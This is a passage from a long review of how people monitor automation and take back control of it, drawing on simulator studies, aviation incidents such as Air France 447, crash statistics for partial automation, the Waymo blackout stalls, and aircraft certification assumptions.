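Crash investigators have to work out afterwards what a driver or pilot noticed and when. In a simulator, researchers can decide when the automation stops, record every glance and pedal movement, and repeat the same event with other people. Researchers who study monitoring test whether people notice a problem when nothing alerts them, as in an assumed handover. Those who study takeovers usually begin with an alert and measure what the driver does next.

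### Complacency in the laboratory

Bainbridge based her claim that people monitor poorly on vigilance studies, in which someone does nothing but watch a display for rare signals. Most operators have other work to do at the same time. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied that situation in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. In two experiments, 40 people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch.

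The routine's reliability stayed low or high throughout for some people and switched between the two every 10 minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people detected substantially fewer of the routine's failures if its reliability was constant than if it switched. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

That last result suggests that the participants could see the failures but had moved their attention to the steering and the fuel. These participants did well when watching was their only task, as it is supposed to be for a Level 2 driver. But drivers add other tasks, as the San Antonio driver did when he looked for directions to a charging station.

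Earlier studies disagree about how much partial automation changes drivers' attention, according to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025). Some recorded a marked increase in glances away from the road, and some found that supervising the car took about as much mental effort as driving it.

It is also unclear whether people's minds wander more when a machine is more reliable. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* tested the hypothesis that they do, using 16 volunteers from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. Mind wandering did not depend on the automation's reliability, but mind wandering did affect how engaged people were in the task. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the result gives some reason to treat daydreaming and complacency as separate problems, since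 an operator who has decided that a machine needs little checking may be concentrating hard on something else.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that complacency affects both beginners and experts and that simple practice does not cure it. It also concludes that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, so manufacturers are unlikely to prevent it with a paragraph in the owner's manual.

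Even drivers who watch the road may fail to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for 30 minutes. The car then failed to respond to an object in its path, either a stationary vehicle or a rubbish bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of them hit the object while looking at it. Explicit instructions about the car's limits did not prevent the crashes.

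Those drivers had apparently seen the object and expected the car to deal with it. They resemble the driver in the earlier worked example, who waits for the car to slow down and runs out of time. A camera that checks only where drivers are looking would have correctly classified them as attentive.

### How much control the person keeps

In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris tested whether people recover better from an automation failure if they have kept part of the work. They gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that can recommend decisions or make them. They varied how much control the person kept, then made the expert system fail.

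People with poor situation awareness took longer to decide what to do after the failure. How much awareness they had lost depended largely on how much control they had kept, and people at intermediate levels of automation did better than those who had only watched. Because reported workload did not change consistently with the level of automation, the researchers thought the most likely cause of the lost awareness was a shift from active to passive thinking. Someone watching a computer choose a route does not have to work out why it is better than the others, as they would if they were choosing it themselves.

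An experiment on simulated combat flying, *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), had a similar result. A computer found and identified the target, and in one condition the pilot kept the final decision to release the weapon. Pilots in that condition responded faster to a monitoring task than pilots with full automation, and the researchers recommended leaving weapon release to the pilot. However, a faster response on a monitoring task does not mean that the pilot can tell when the computer has picked the wrong target. The Patriot crew shot down the Tornado even though they probably authorised the launch themselves.

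Other experiments contradict this pattern. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports that people doing a dynamic control task tended to have better situation awareness at higher levels of automation, perhaps because the automation freed their attention.

### Does more automation mean worse recovery?

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, describe an expected trade-off in which more automation improves performance and lowers workload while the machine works, but makes performance worse when it fails. Some researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which rises when a machine does more of a task or takes over later stages of it, such as choosing an action after analysing the information.

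Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A value of +1 means the result rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means it fell with every step.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
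| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |

The correlations are between ranks, so they show how consistently recovery got worse but not how many seconds people lost. Of the nine experiments on recovery, five found that it got worse with more automation, three found almost no relation, and one found that it got better.

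The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing or carrying out actions, with a correlation with recovery of −0.90. This fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation, since choosing is the step that keeps a person thinking. But only two of the six experiments measured recovery, so the figure is promising but tentative.

The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students, which makes the results less useful for predicting what professionals will do. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. Eight crews worked through procedures with a computerised system that did none, some or most of the steps, and during each scenario a valve failed to close. The crews handled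 the failure about equally well at every degree of automation. Their workload did not fall with more automation, as the theory predicted it would, and their measured situation awareness rose.

Wickens and colleagues raised five objections. The failure was in the valve, while the procedure system kept working. The awareness test asked operators how important various plant readings were, rather than what the readings were at the time, so they could answer from general knowledge. The operators said that higher degrees of automation left them more out of the loop. Eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference, and the study did not measure routine performance for comparison with performance during the failure.

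The objection about the valve matters less for late handovers than for the theory. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) points out that a safety event can occur even when automation works as designed, and Air France 447 is an example. However, the nuclear crews had a working assistant throughout, while the pilots of that flight lost theirs.

The small number of crews is a more serious problem. With eight crews, a standard paired comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. A smaller loss could go undetected and still matter in a real emergency. Each crew also dealt with a stuck valve in all four scenarios, so this fault could have surprised them only once or so.

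In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the objections and kept their conclusion that there is little evidence for the lumberjack effect in complex work. In a related exchange, they argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers should build up principles from studies of real work rather than extend trends from simple tasks. *Impact of Automation*, by Balfe and colleagues, offers some support from another complex control setting. Workload fell as automation increased, even during disruptions, and performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. By the same reasoning, though, findings from control rooms may not apply to cars.

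The dispute is therefore still open for trained crews following procedures. Drivers are more like the participants in the experiments that showed the trade-off. Researchers have found the effect to be worse in continuous control tasks and when other tasks compete for attention, and driving involves both. A driver also works alone, without a written procedure, and has seconds to respond, while a nuclear crew may have minutes.

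### The standard takeover experiment

In a typical takeover experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator. The car drives itself along a motorway while the volunteer reads, watches a video or talks on the phone. Then the car meets a situation the system can't handle, such as a crashed car blocking the lane. The system sounds a takeover request a fixed number of seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. The researchers record when the driver first steers or brakes, and how the manoeuvre turns out.

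Liang and colleagues report that average takeover times range from 0.69 s in one study to 19.79 s in another. Researchers have recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 s. A budget of 7 s is common in studies of distracted drivers, but an early study that used it found that drivers still had poor situation awareness.

Much of the variation in takeover time comes from what is happening on the road. In one experiment in the review, young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 s to take over in light traffic and 3.52 s in heavy traffic. A phone conversation in light traffic raised the average only to 2.76 s. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *When Context Dominates*, a simulator study that tested two hazards, a pedestrian and a crashed car, with three levels of distraction: none, a conversation and a memory task. The type of hazard affected the takeover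 more than the distraction did, and pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres.

The hazards may explain part of that difference, since a driver can steer past a crashed car but may have to wait for a pedestrian. People can talk or remember numbers while looking at the road, so neither experiment shows that screens are harmless. In another experiment, drivers who had been reading took longer, averaging 3.61 s if they were young and 4.33 s if they were old, although their situation was less urgent.

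### A hand on the wheel

Some researchers measure takeover time up to the moment the driver presses a button or puts a hand back on the wheel. Liang and colleagues measure up to the first deliberate steering or braking, because the time people take to put their hands back on the wheel hardly changes between situations. Grabbing the wheel may be mostly a reflex, but deciding what to do next takes longer when the scene is complicated. A study that stops measuring at the first touch will therefore miss most of what makes a handover difficult.

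A driver who steers deliberately has only begun to take back control. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3*, cite several studies in which fast responses went together with smaller safety margins, abrupt braking or large sideways movements. The Xiaomi driver near Tongling began to steer and brake about one second after the warning, which would be an excellent result in a takeover experiment, but three people died in the crash.

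Judging the rest of the manoeuvre is harder than timing its start. Liang and colleagues counted 38 different indicators of how well a takeover went, with no agreed standard. One is the minimum time to collision, which is how close, in seconds, the car came to hitting something. A driver can keep this value high by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable and may endanger the traffic behind, yet some researchers treat a high value as a sign of a good takeover. Studies that use different indicators can therefore rank the same alerts in opposite orders.

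### Why averages mislead

Takeover times usually have a long tail on the slow side, and the average says little about it.

In one experiment, drivers at 120 km/h received a request to take over 7 s before they would reach an obstacle. In medium traffic, young drivers with no other task took 3.32 s on average to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.44 s. Braking hard, at 7 m/s², a car needs the distance it would cover in 2.4 s at 120 km/h to stop. That leaves the driver 4.6 s to respond, so the average driver would have 1.3 s to spare.

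The log-normal distribution is a common way to describe response times with a long slow tail. If these drivers' times follow it, the same average and standard deviation give these estimates:

| Share of drivers who could stop in time | Longest takeover time among them | Request needed before the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 s | 5.4 s |
| 84% | 4.6 s | 7.0 s |
| 95% | 6.0 s | 8.4 s |
| 99% | 8.0 s | 10.4 s |

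About one driver in six would be too late to stop with the 7 s warning, even though the average driver would have enough time. Many of those late drivers could change lanes instead, and late braking still reduces the speed of an impact, so this is not a predicted crash rate. To give 99 drivers in 100 enough time to stop, a designer would need to provide almost twice the warning that is enough for half of them.

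Times also varied widely in another experiment, in which drivers who had 10 s to take back control took between 1.4 and 6.7 s, with a median of 3.5 s. The slowest of a few dozen volunteers is unlikely to be as slow as the slowest of a million customers, some of whom will be asleep.

### What earlier and staged alerts change

Drivers respond more slowly when they have more time, which uses up some of the extra time. The table shows how much time was left after the average driver's first input in two of the experiments that Liang and colleagues reviewed.

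| Speed | Time from request to obstacle or limit | Average takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 km/h | 5 s | 2.10 s | 2.9 s |
| 120 km/h | 7 s | 2.89 s | 4.1 s |
| 60 km/h | 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.9 s |
| 60 km/h | 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.0 s |
| 60 km/h | 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.5 s |
| 60 km/h | 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.9 s |

In the experiment at 120 km/h, drivers given two more seconds of warning took 0.8 s longer to make their first input, which left them 1.2 s more for the manoeuvre. A slower response can be a good sign, since the driver may be looking around before acting. Takeover time also depends partly on the length of the warning. An engineer who measures 2.1 s with a 5 s warning has measured how fast people act under pressure, and may wrongly conclude that they need only 2.1 s.

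Most of the recommended time is for what comes after the driver's first input. In the studies for which Liang and colleagues could calculate this remaining time, the recommended budgets left drivers an average of 6 s after a takeover time of 2.65 s. In one study that varied the remaining time from 3 to 6 s, drivers needed at least 4 s to keep collisions below the limit the researchers had set.

The right warning time also depends on the speed and the driver. One study found 7 s suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h. In another, older drivers preferred a 45 s warning over a 15 s one. Liang and colleagues propose an adjustable warning, which would accommodate these differences better, but sensors that estimate a driver's mental state are still experimental.

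The form of the alert makes less difference than its timing. In one experiment, drivers watching a video took 2.42 s to respond to a visual signal alone and 1.88 s to one combined with a vibration. This saving is useful because a car at 120 km/h travels 18 m in that time, but an earlier request can give the driver much more time.

Staged alerts are meant to give drivers time to prepare without raising false alarms. An early signal warns the driver that a handover is coming, and a later one tells the driver to take over. Wang and colleagues tested a variant in which an experimenter released peppermint scent either with an alarm sound or 3 s before it. Technical problems left only 33 usable trials out of 54, from 18 participants, so the results cannot show which timing is best.

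Two of the eight people who were given the scent early said afterwards that they had noticed it, compared with eight of the 13 who were given it with the sound. In a pilot test, people noticed the scent about 3 s after the experimenter sprayed it, so the "early" scent probably reached drivers at about the same time as the sound. A driver's time budget may therefore start later than the time recorded in the software's log.

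Staged alerts also work only if the car can predict when it will reach its limit. They suit a known construction site or the end of a mapped motorway, but would not have helped the drivers of the two Fords.

### Pilots who did not expect a stall

Pilots train for sudden failures far more than drivers do, so they are a harder test of whether preparation helps. The Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR describes their difficulty as having to switch from monitoring very reliable systems to making decisions and taking full control. After Air France 447 crashed, the BEA argued that knowing how to end a stall is not enough if a pilot has to remember it while startled.

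In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) put 18 airline pilots through stalls, wind shear and engine failures in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots responded well when the events came in the form they knew from training. When similar events came unexpectedly, responses varied much more from pilot to pilot, and some were slow or inappropriate.

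In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman and colleagues (2017) had twenty airline pilots recover from a stall in a motion simulator, once when they expected it and once when they did not. The pilots had more trouble following the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them. Each pilot flew both versions, so differences in ability between pilots cannot explain the result.

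These experiments support the BEA's general point and suggest that the Air France co-pilots' simulator exercise, which they knew was coming, was limited preparation for a real failure. They cannot show that different training would have saved that flight. But in a later simulator study, Landman and colleagues found that pilots with varied, unpredictable training coped better with a surprise than pilots who had practised predictable exercises.

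### Which flying skills fade

The International Air Transport Association has warned that continuous use of automation could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly, according to *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*. This warning resembles Bainbridge's prediction about manual skill, but it does not specify which parts of the skill are at risk.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly still sound, even among those who said they seldom practised. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more from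 the flight while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

Bainbridge was therefore probably right that knowledge fades without practice, but too pessimistic about manual skill, at least for experienced pilots. In the timing condition, lack of practice seems to increase the time needed to understand and decide more than the time needed to act. Regular hand-flying on a clear day would then not be enough, because it exercises manual skill, which fades least. Pilots would also need practice at navigating and diagnosing faults without the usual displays.

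The study compared pilots with different habits and did not follow the same pilots for years, so it cannot show how fast any skill fades. It also provides little evidence about skills that pilots never had, such as high-altitude hand-flying for the Air France co-pilots.

### What laboratories leave out

Parasuraman and colleagues produced complacency in only about 20 minutes with a machine that failed repeatedly. Real automation is far more reliable. Gouraud and colleagues write in their review that operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of a failure. At that rate, researchers would have to run 20 million half-hour sessions to see one failure on average, so they make failures much more common in experiments. This probably keeps participants more alert than people who have used a system for months without trouble.

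Participants in studies of automated driving can also guess that the car will eventually hand over control, and after the first request they know what it sounds like. The first event is the best guide to real use, but each person can provide only one. Researchers therefore often repeat events and average the results, which makes the experiment cheaper but means that participants are less surprised by the later requests.

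The effect of real danger is harder to predict. Fear may speed up some people and confuse others. Drivers may also behave more casually in a simulator because nobody can get hurt, and many stop watching the road and use a tablet only because the researcher told them to. Liang and colleagues compare the simulator average of 2.72 s with an average of 1.14 s, which they calculate from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported. But the manufacturers' figures come largely from trained test drivers who were watching a prototype for mistakes, and this may explain more of the gap than real danger does.

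Researchers cannot ethically let an unsuspecting driver approach a real lorry at 115 km/h. The closest substitute is a harmless obstacle on a closed track, which Victor and colleagues used, but their participants still knew they were in a test.

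## Records of ordinary service

Researchers need records of ordinary flights and drives to find out how often handovers happen in normal use and how often they end well, because accident investigators study handovers that ended badly and experimenters study ones they arranged themselves. Airlines, regulators, insurers and carmakers keep many such records, but few of the records include a direct count of handovers.

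### Other crews who lost their airspeed

During its investigation of Air France 447, the BEA looked for other Airbus A330s and A340s that had lost reliable airspeed data in cruise. It found 13 cases, from five airlines, with a crew report and enough recorded data to study. The autopilot disconnected by itself on all 13 flights, between 34,000 and 39,000 ft, so these crews had much the same announced handover as the Air France pilots. On one flight the airspeed data stayed invalid for 3 minutes 20 seconds, more than three times as long as on Flight 447.

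None of the 13 aircraft left its flight envelope, and every crew got the autopilot and automatic throttle back. Yet the BEA found no sign that any crew had used the unreliable-airspeed procedure. Four crews did not identify the problem correctly, including two that thought the angle-of-attack readings disagreed.

Most of these pilots held the nose near its cruise position or descended, so they kept the long time budget that the Air France pilots lost by climbing. Some may also have been lucky. On five flights, the thrust stayed frozen for more than a minute after the automatic throttle disconnected, which would have been dangerous if it had frozen at a low setting. Two crews re-engaged the autopilot when two airspeed readings agreed but were both wrong, so it could have moved the controls in ways that did not suit the aircraft's real speed.

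The BEA described a TAM flight from 2003, which it left out of the 13 flights because it had no crew report. After at least two probes iced up, both pilots pulled back, one of them as far as the stick would go, and the nose later reached 13 degrees. The flight resembles the start of the Air France accident more closely than any of the 13 does.

| | The 13 flights | TAM, 2003 | Air France 447 |
|---|---|---|---|
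| Airspeed procedure | No crew used it | Not known | Crew did not use it |
| First response | Mostly held cruise attitude or descended | Both pilots pulled back | One pilot pulled back |
| Response to stall warning | Warning on nine flights, followed by five deliberate descents | Strong nose-down movements | Full thrust, and kept pulling back |
| Change in height | About 1,000 ft at most, apart from the descents | Less than 600 ft | Climbed nearly 3,000 ft, then stalled |

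The 13 other crews also skipped the procedure, so skipping it cannot be what set the Air France flight apart, although someone who read only that flight's report might conclude that it caused the accident. Pulling back does not fully explain the difference either, because the TAM pilots did that and recovered. They lowered the nose when the stall warning sounded, whereas the Air France pilot kept raising it. The comparison therefore points to the response to the stall warning, but one flight is weak evidence for this.

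Thirteen safe outcomes are also consistent with a high risk. If one such event in five ended in disaster, 13 safe outcomes in a row would still happen about 5% of the time. The BEA also compared accounts from 17 similar events, including two of the 13. Many crews found the stall warning surprising and thought it did not fit the situation. Some were sure their airspeeds were wrong and took the procedure's title to mean it was for crews in doubt. These accounts help explain why pilots skip the procedure, but they cannot show how often such events end well, since only crews who survived could give them.

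### Observers in the cockpit

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group's *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) is a much broader study of how pilots use automation. The group included specialists from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), airlines, manufacturers and universities. Their report draws on 26 accidents, 20 major incidents, 734 reports that pilots and air traffic staff filed about their own experiences, and records from 9,155 ordinary flights on which a trained observer watched the crew. Most of this evidence is now more than 15 years old.

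The observers recorded an aircraft malfunction on 20% of ordinary flights. Investigators had named a malfunction as a factor in only 15% of the accidents, or about four of the 26. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because an observer notes any malfunction that the crew has to deal with, while an investigator lists only those that contributed to the accident.

Neither figure is a count of handovers, because the autopilot can keep flying through many malfunctions and can disconnect when nothing has broken. The observations do show that crews routinely deal with unplanned events. Only one flight in ten followed the plan the crew had originally entered into the flight management system.

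Mode errors appeared in the records of both accidents and ordinary flights. Investigators had found mode-selection errors in seven of the 26 accidents (27%). On ordinary flights, pilots' use of modes contributed to more than 40% of the poor or marginal ratings that observers gave for use of automation during climb and descent. Calling out and cross-checking each mode did not fully protect crews from confusion. The crews who avoided confusion had worked out beforehand what a mode would do and had discussed it in more detail than their procedures required.

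The observers also found that poor cross-checking rarely had bad consequences, because the automation was nearly always right. After hundreds of uneventful flights, pilots can therefore come to believe that checking achieves little. This attitude resembles the complacency seen in laboratory experiments. One airline called it a "lack of suspicion" and was trying to train its pilots out of it.

Pilots may behave better when an observer sits behind them, so these records may understate how often crews skip checks. The records also provide little evidence about rare events. A sample of 9,155 flights has about a 40% chance of containing no instance of an event that happens once in 10,000 flights.

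The study led to further advice from ACT ARC, a committee on airline training, whose *Recommendation 16-10* addressed how airlines should manage an aircraft's flight path. ACT ARC later warned that automating the handling of information may also reduce pilots' skill and engagement. The working group had complained that very few sources recorded what pilots did right. Ten years later, *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, a study for the FAA by Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023), still called for data on how crews cope in daily operations.

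### Hindsight and selection

The working group's observers found that crews abandoned only 3% of unstable approaches. The other 97% ended in a safe landing, although about one in ten of those landings exceeded some limit, such as touching down slightly too far along the runway. When crews did go around, they exceeded some limit 98% of the time. The crews of Asiana 214 and Turkish Airlines 1951 also continued approaches that they should have abandoned. This looked reckless after the crashes, but that judgment may reflect hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that people should have seen it coming.

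The two crews therefore did what most crews do, and experience had probably taught them it was safe. The rule may still be right, since a rule that prevents a rare disaster will seem unnecessary on almost every flight. But if nearly everyone breaks it, investigators learn more by asking why most pilots continue than what was wrong with these two crews.

Even if investigators could forget the outcome, accident reports would still cover only flights that ended badly, so nobody could calculate from them how likely a handover is to go wrong. The common claim that human error plays a part in up to 80% of accidents has the same limitation. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA paper, points out that people have used this figure to argue for reducing or removing the role of pilots, although it leaves out the accidents that pilots prevent.

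That omission could be large. If crews deal with a malfunction on 20% of flights, they do so 200,000 times per million flights. Suppose one in 10,000 of those malfunctions would have caused an accident without a pilot. Pilots would then prevent 20 accidents per million flights, several times as many as airlines actually have. The one in 10,000 is a guess, and nobody has measured the true figure.

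Studying only successes causes the opposite error. Sarter and colleagues analysed 14 accidents in which the crew prevented a worse outcome, and identified calmness, persistence and good communication among the reasons. Other crews may have been just as calm and persistent and still crashed. The researchers partly addressed this by also comparing five aircraft that had lost power in both engines, with different outcomes. As in the BEA's comparison, the emergency was roughly the same in each case, so they could look for what differed afterwards.

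A single case can still disprove some claims. Boeing's safety board had decided that pilots would have enough warnings to deal with a false altimeter reading in time, but a crash near Amsterdam showed that this was not always true. Investigations also show how a failure unfolds, which a crash rate does not.

### Crash rates with partial automation

Cars crash far more often than airliners, so researchers can compare whole fleets. In the United States, much of this work comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and its partner, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI). HLDI's claims data come from insurers that cover 85% of the country's private passenger vehicles.

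Hagerty's *Research Offers Little Evidence That Partial Automation Prevents Crashes* reports that Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 with collision warning and automatic braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Automatic braking reduced such claims by 13% among BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017. Adding partial automation did not clearly reduce these claims further for either manufacturer.

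A real benefit could easily go unnoticed in insurance claims, because they don't show what kind of road the car was on or whether the system was engaged. Suppose 10% of claims come from motorways, drivers there use the system half the time, and it prevents 30% of crashes while in use. Total claims would fall by only 1.5%, which would be hard to distinguish from chance.

IIHS therefore also used police reports. *Convenience or safety system?* (2024) compares crashes per mile on motorways and similar roads, counting only rear-end and lane-departure crashes, which partial automation should prevent. Automotive Dive reports that BMWs with partial automation did no better than BMWs with simpler aids, while Nissans with it had fewer of these crashes. As a check, the study includes roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom use the system. If the equipped cars also crashed less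 on those roads, the difference would probably be due to their drivers or their other equipment.

IIHS found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, which is weaker than evidence that it has no effect. The system might prevent some crashes and cause about as many others through late handovers, leaving the total unchanged. The cars studied were older models, so the result may not apply to newer hands-free systems such as BlueCruise. Still, the finding weakens a manufacturer's argument if it defends a late handover by pointing to the crashes its system prevents, because automatic braking provides a measurable benefit without requiring the driver to supervise a machine for hours.

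### Gaps in US crash reports

US manufacturers have had to report serious crashes involving driving automation since 2021, but they can report only the crashes they know about. When the NTSB investigated the two fatal BlueCruise crashes, it found that Ford's cars did not directly transmit signs of a crash, such as an airbag inflating. It also found that manufacturers differed in how many crashes they reported and where they got their information, and concluded that the federal data were probably incomplete.

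A manufacturer with better data can therefore look more dangerous. If two manufacturers each have 100 serious crashes, and the first learns of 90 from its cars while the second learns of 30 from customers and news stories, the first will appear to have three times as many.

No federal rule requires cars to record what their partial automation was doing, so investigators of a crash may lack important details. Calculating crash rates would also require the number of miles driven with the system engaged. Crash reports do not include drivers who take over just in time, so the reports cannot show what share of handovers go well.

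### Hundreds of cars waiting for help

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm a decision. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and sometimes wait for a person to confirm that they can go. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Waymo as saying its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation arrived faster than staff could answer them.

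In a filing to California's transport regulator, Waymo (2026) gave figures for the hours between noon and 11 p.m.

| | |
|---|---|
| Cars that operated in the affected area | 829 |
| Stops of at least two minutes by a car that could not proceed without outside help | 1,593 |
| Stops that ended with the car driving on by itself | More than 96% |
| Requests began to far exceed the usual number | About 5 p.m. |
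| Waymo suspended its service | About 5:55 p.m. |

Waymo added that some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that some cars may not have needed the help. It did not give response times, so outsiders cannot tell how long a typical car waited.

A small increase in requests can cause long delays once staff are fully occupied. In a made-up example, 20 people each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, hardly any car waits long. At 50 a minute, the queue grows by 10 every minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting. The next car to send a request will wait seven and a half minutes. In the timing condition, this wait is added to the time a person needs to understand and decide.

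A company that staffs for an average day assumes that its cars will need help at different times, but a power cut gives them all the same problem at once. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

Because the cars' fallback was to wait, the delays caused obstruction instead of high-speed crashes. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative told regulators that stalled cars had blocked emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* summarises a city hearing at which the company said that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency services. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests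 and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. The second change addresses the cause more directly, because cars should send fewer requests once they have been told about a power cut.

### Does automation prevent more accidents than it causes?

Manufacturers and many safety researchers argue that automation prevents more accidents than late handovers cause. If so, removing it because of some well-known disasters would cost lives. For a given distance, the claim is that this sum is positive:

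*net benefit = accidents prevented − (handovers × share that are late × share of late handovers that end in an accident)*

For example, a car that hands over once every 100 miles does so 10,000 times in a million miles. If 1% of those handovers are late and 1% of the late ones end in a crash, late handovers cause one crash per million miles. The system then has to prevent more than one crash per million miles to be worth having. If 3% are late, it has to prevent more than three. Whether the system is worth having depends heavily on small percentages that can't be worked out from insurance claims or crash reports.

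In aviation the argument is persuasive but hard to test. The working group said automated systems had contributed significantly to the lowest accident rate in the industry's history. But training, procedures and the collection of safety data improved over the same years, and no comparable airline kept flying without automation.

For cars, the best support comes from vehicles that do not hand control to a driver. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared driverless Waymo cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. To make the crashes comparable, they judged from each Waymo crash's description whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. The Waymo cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile, and ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates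 as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. At those rates, Waymo cars had roughly 64 crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 203.

The comparison may understate the difference, because drivers do not report every crash that they should. But it provides little evidence about partial automation, because a Waymo car has to deal with a stopped vehicle itself, while a partially automated car can leave that to a driver who may not be looking. Teoh and colleagues limit their conclusions to the driverless cars they studied, and warn that reading every crash description will become impractical as fleets grow.

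Even a large net benefit from automation would not justify every design. The 737's automation may have prevented many accidents, but it would have prevented at least one more if it had compared the readings from the aircraft's two altimeters. A regulator deciding whether to require such a change needs to compare the existing system with an improved one, as well as with no automation.

A proper test for cars would need the miles driven with the system on and off, by type of road, weather and time of day. It would also need a record of every handover, including silent ones, and of how quickly the driver responded. All manufacturers would have to detect and report crashes in the same way. Random assignment would be better still, because drivers who choose to buy or use automation may differ from those who do not. When manufacturers release a new feature in stages, they could choose at random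 which cars receive it first.

The test would also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference in crash rates, researchers would need about 1,500 crashes in the group with the higher rate. At four crashes per million miles, that means about 370 million miles of driving in each group. Fatal crashes occur roughly once per 100 million miles in the United States, so the same test for them would take about 150 billion miles per group. Researchers would have to rely partly on less serious events, such as slow takeovers and hard braking, and first establish how well these predict fatal crashes.

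## What design and certification documents assume about people

Manufacturers have to predict what people will do when the automation reaches a limit, because they cannot wait for hundreds of millions of miles of service before deciding whether a system is safe. Regulators approve designs partly on the basis of that prediction. The usual argument is that the remaining risk is acceptable because every component meets its specification or fails rarely enough, and a trained person will deal with whatever the automation does not handle, correctly and within a given time.

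The argument is sound if both premises are true. Engineers check the premise about components with laboratory tests, failure rates and inspections, but they often check the premise about people much less thoroughly. The US Army assumed that Patriot operators would compensate for misclassified tracks, and Boeing's safety board assumed that 737 pilots would notice the effects of a false altimeter reading in time. Two other cases, lost airspeed data on Airbus aircraft and unwanted trim on the Boeing 737 MAX, show where manufacturers recorded such assumptions and how they tested them.

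### What a "major" rating allows

Aircraft manufacturers rate each possible failure by its expected effect. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure has to be. Above "minor", the scale in common use looks roughly like this:

| Rating | Expected effect | Highest accepted frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Less control or redundancy, or more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or a crew too overloaded to be reliable | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
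| Catastrophic | Deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion flight hours |

Whether a failure is rated major or hazardous depends partly on the crew, so an engineer who rates it major is assuming that the pilots will cope with it.

That decision can carry a lot of weight. Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, the most that a major rating allows, and the aircraft crashes whenever the crew responds wrongly. To keep such crashes down to one in a billion hours, crews could respond wrongly only this often:

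*(1 / 1,000,000,000) ÷ (1 / 100,000) = 1 in 10,000*

The rules do not require manufacturers to do this calculation, because manufacturers may assume that the operator will respond correctly. Confirming the figure from service records would take about 30,000 such failures with no crashes.

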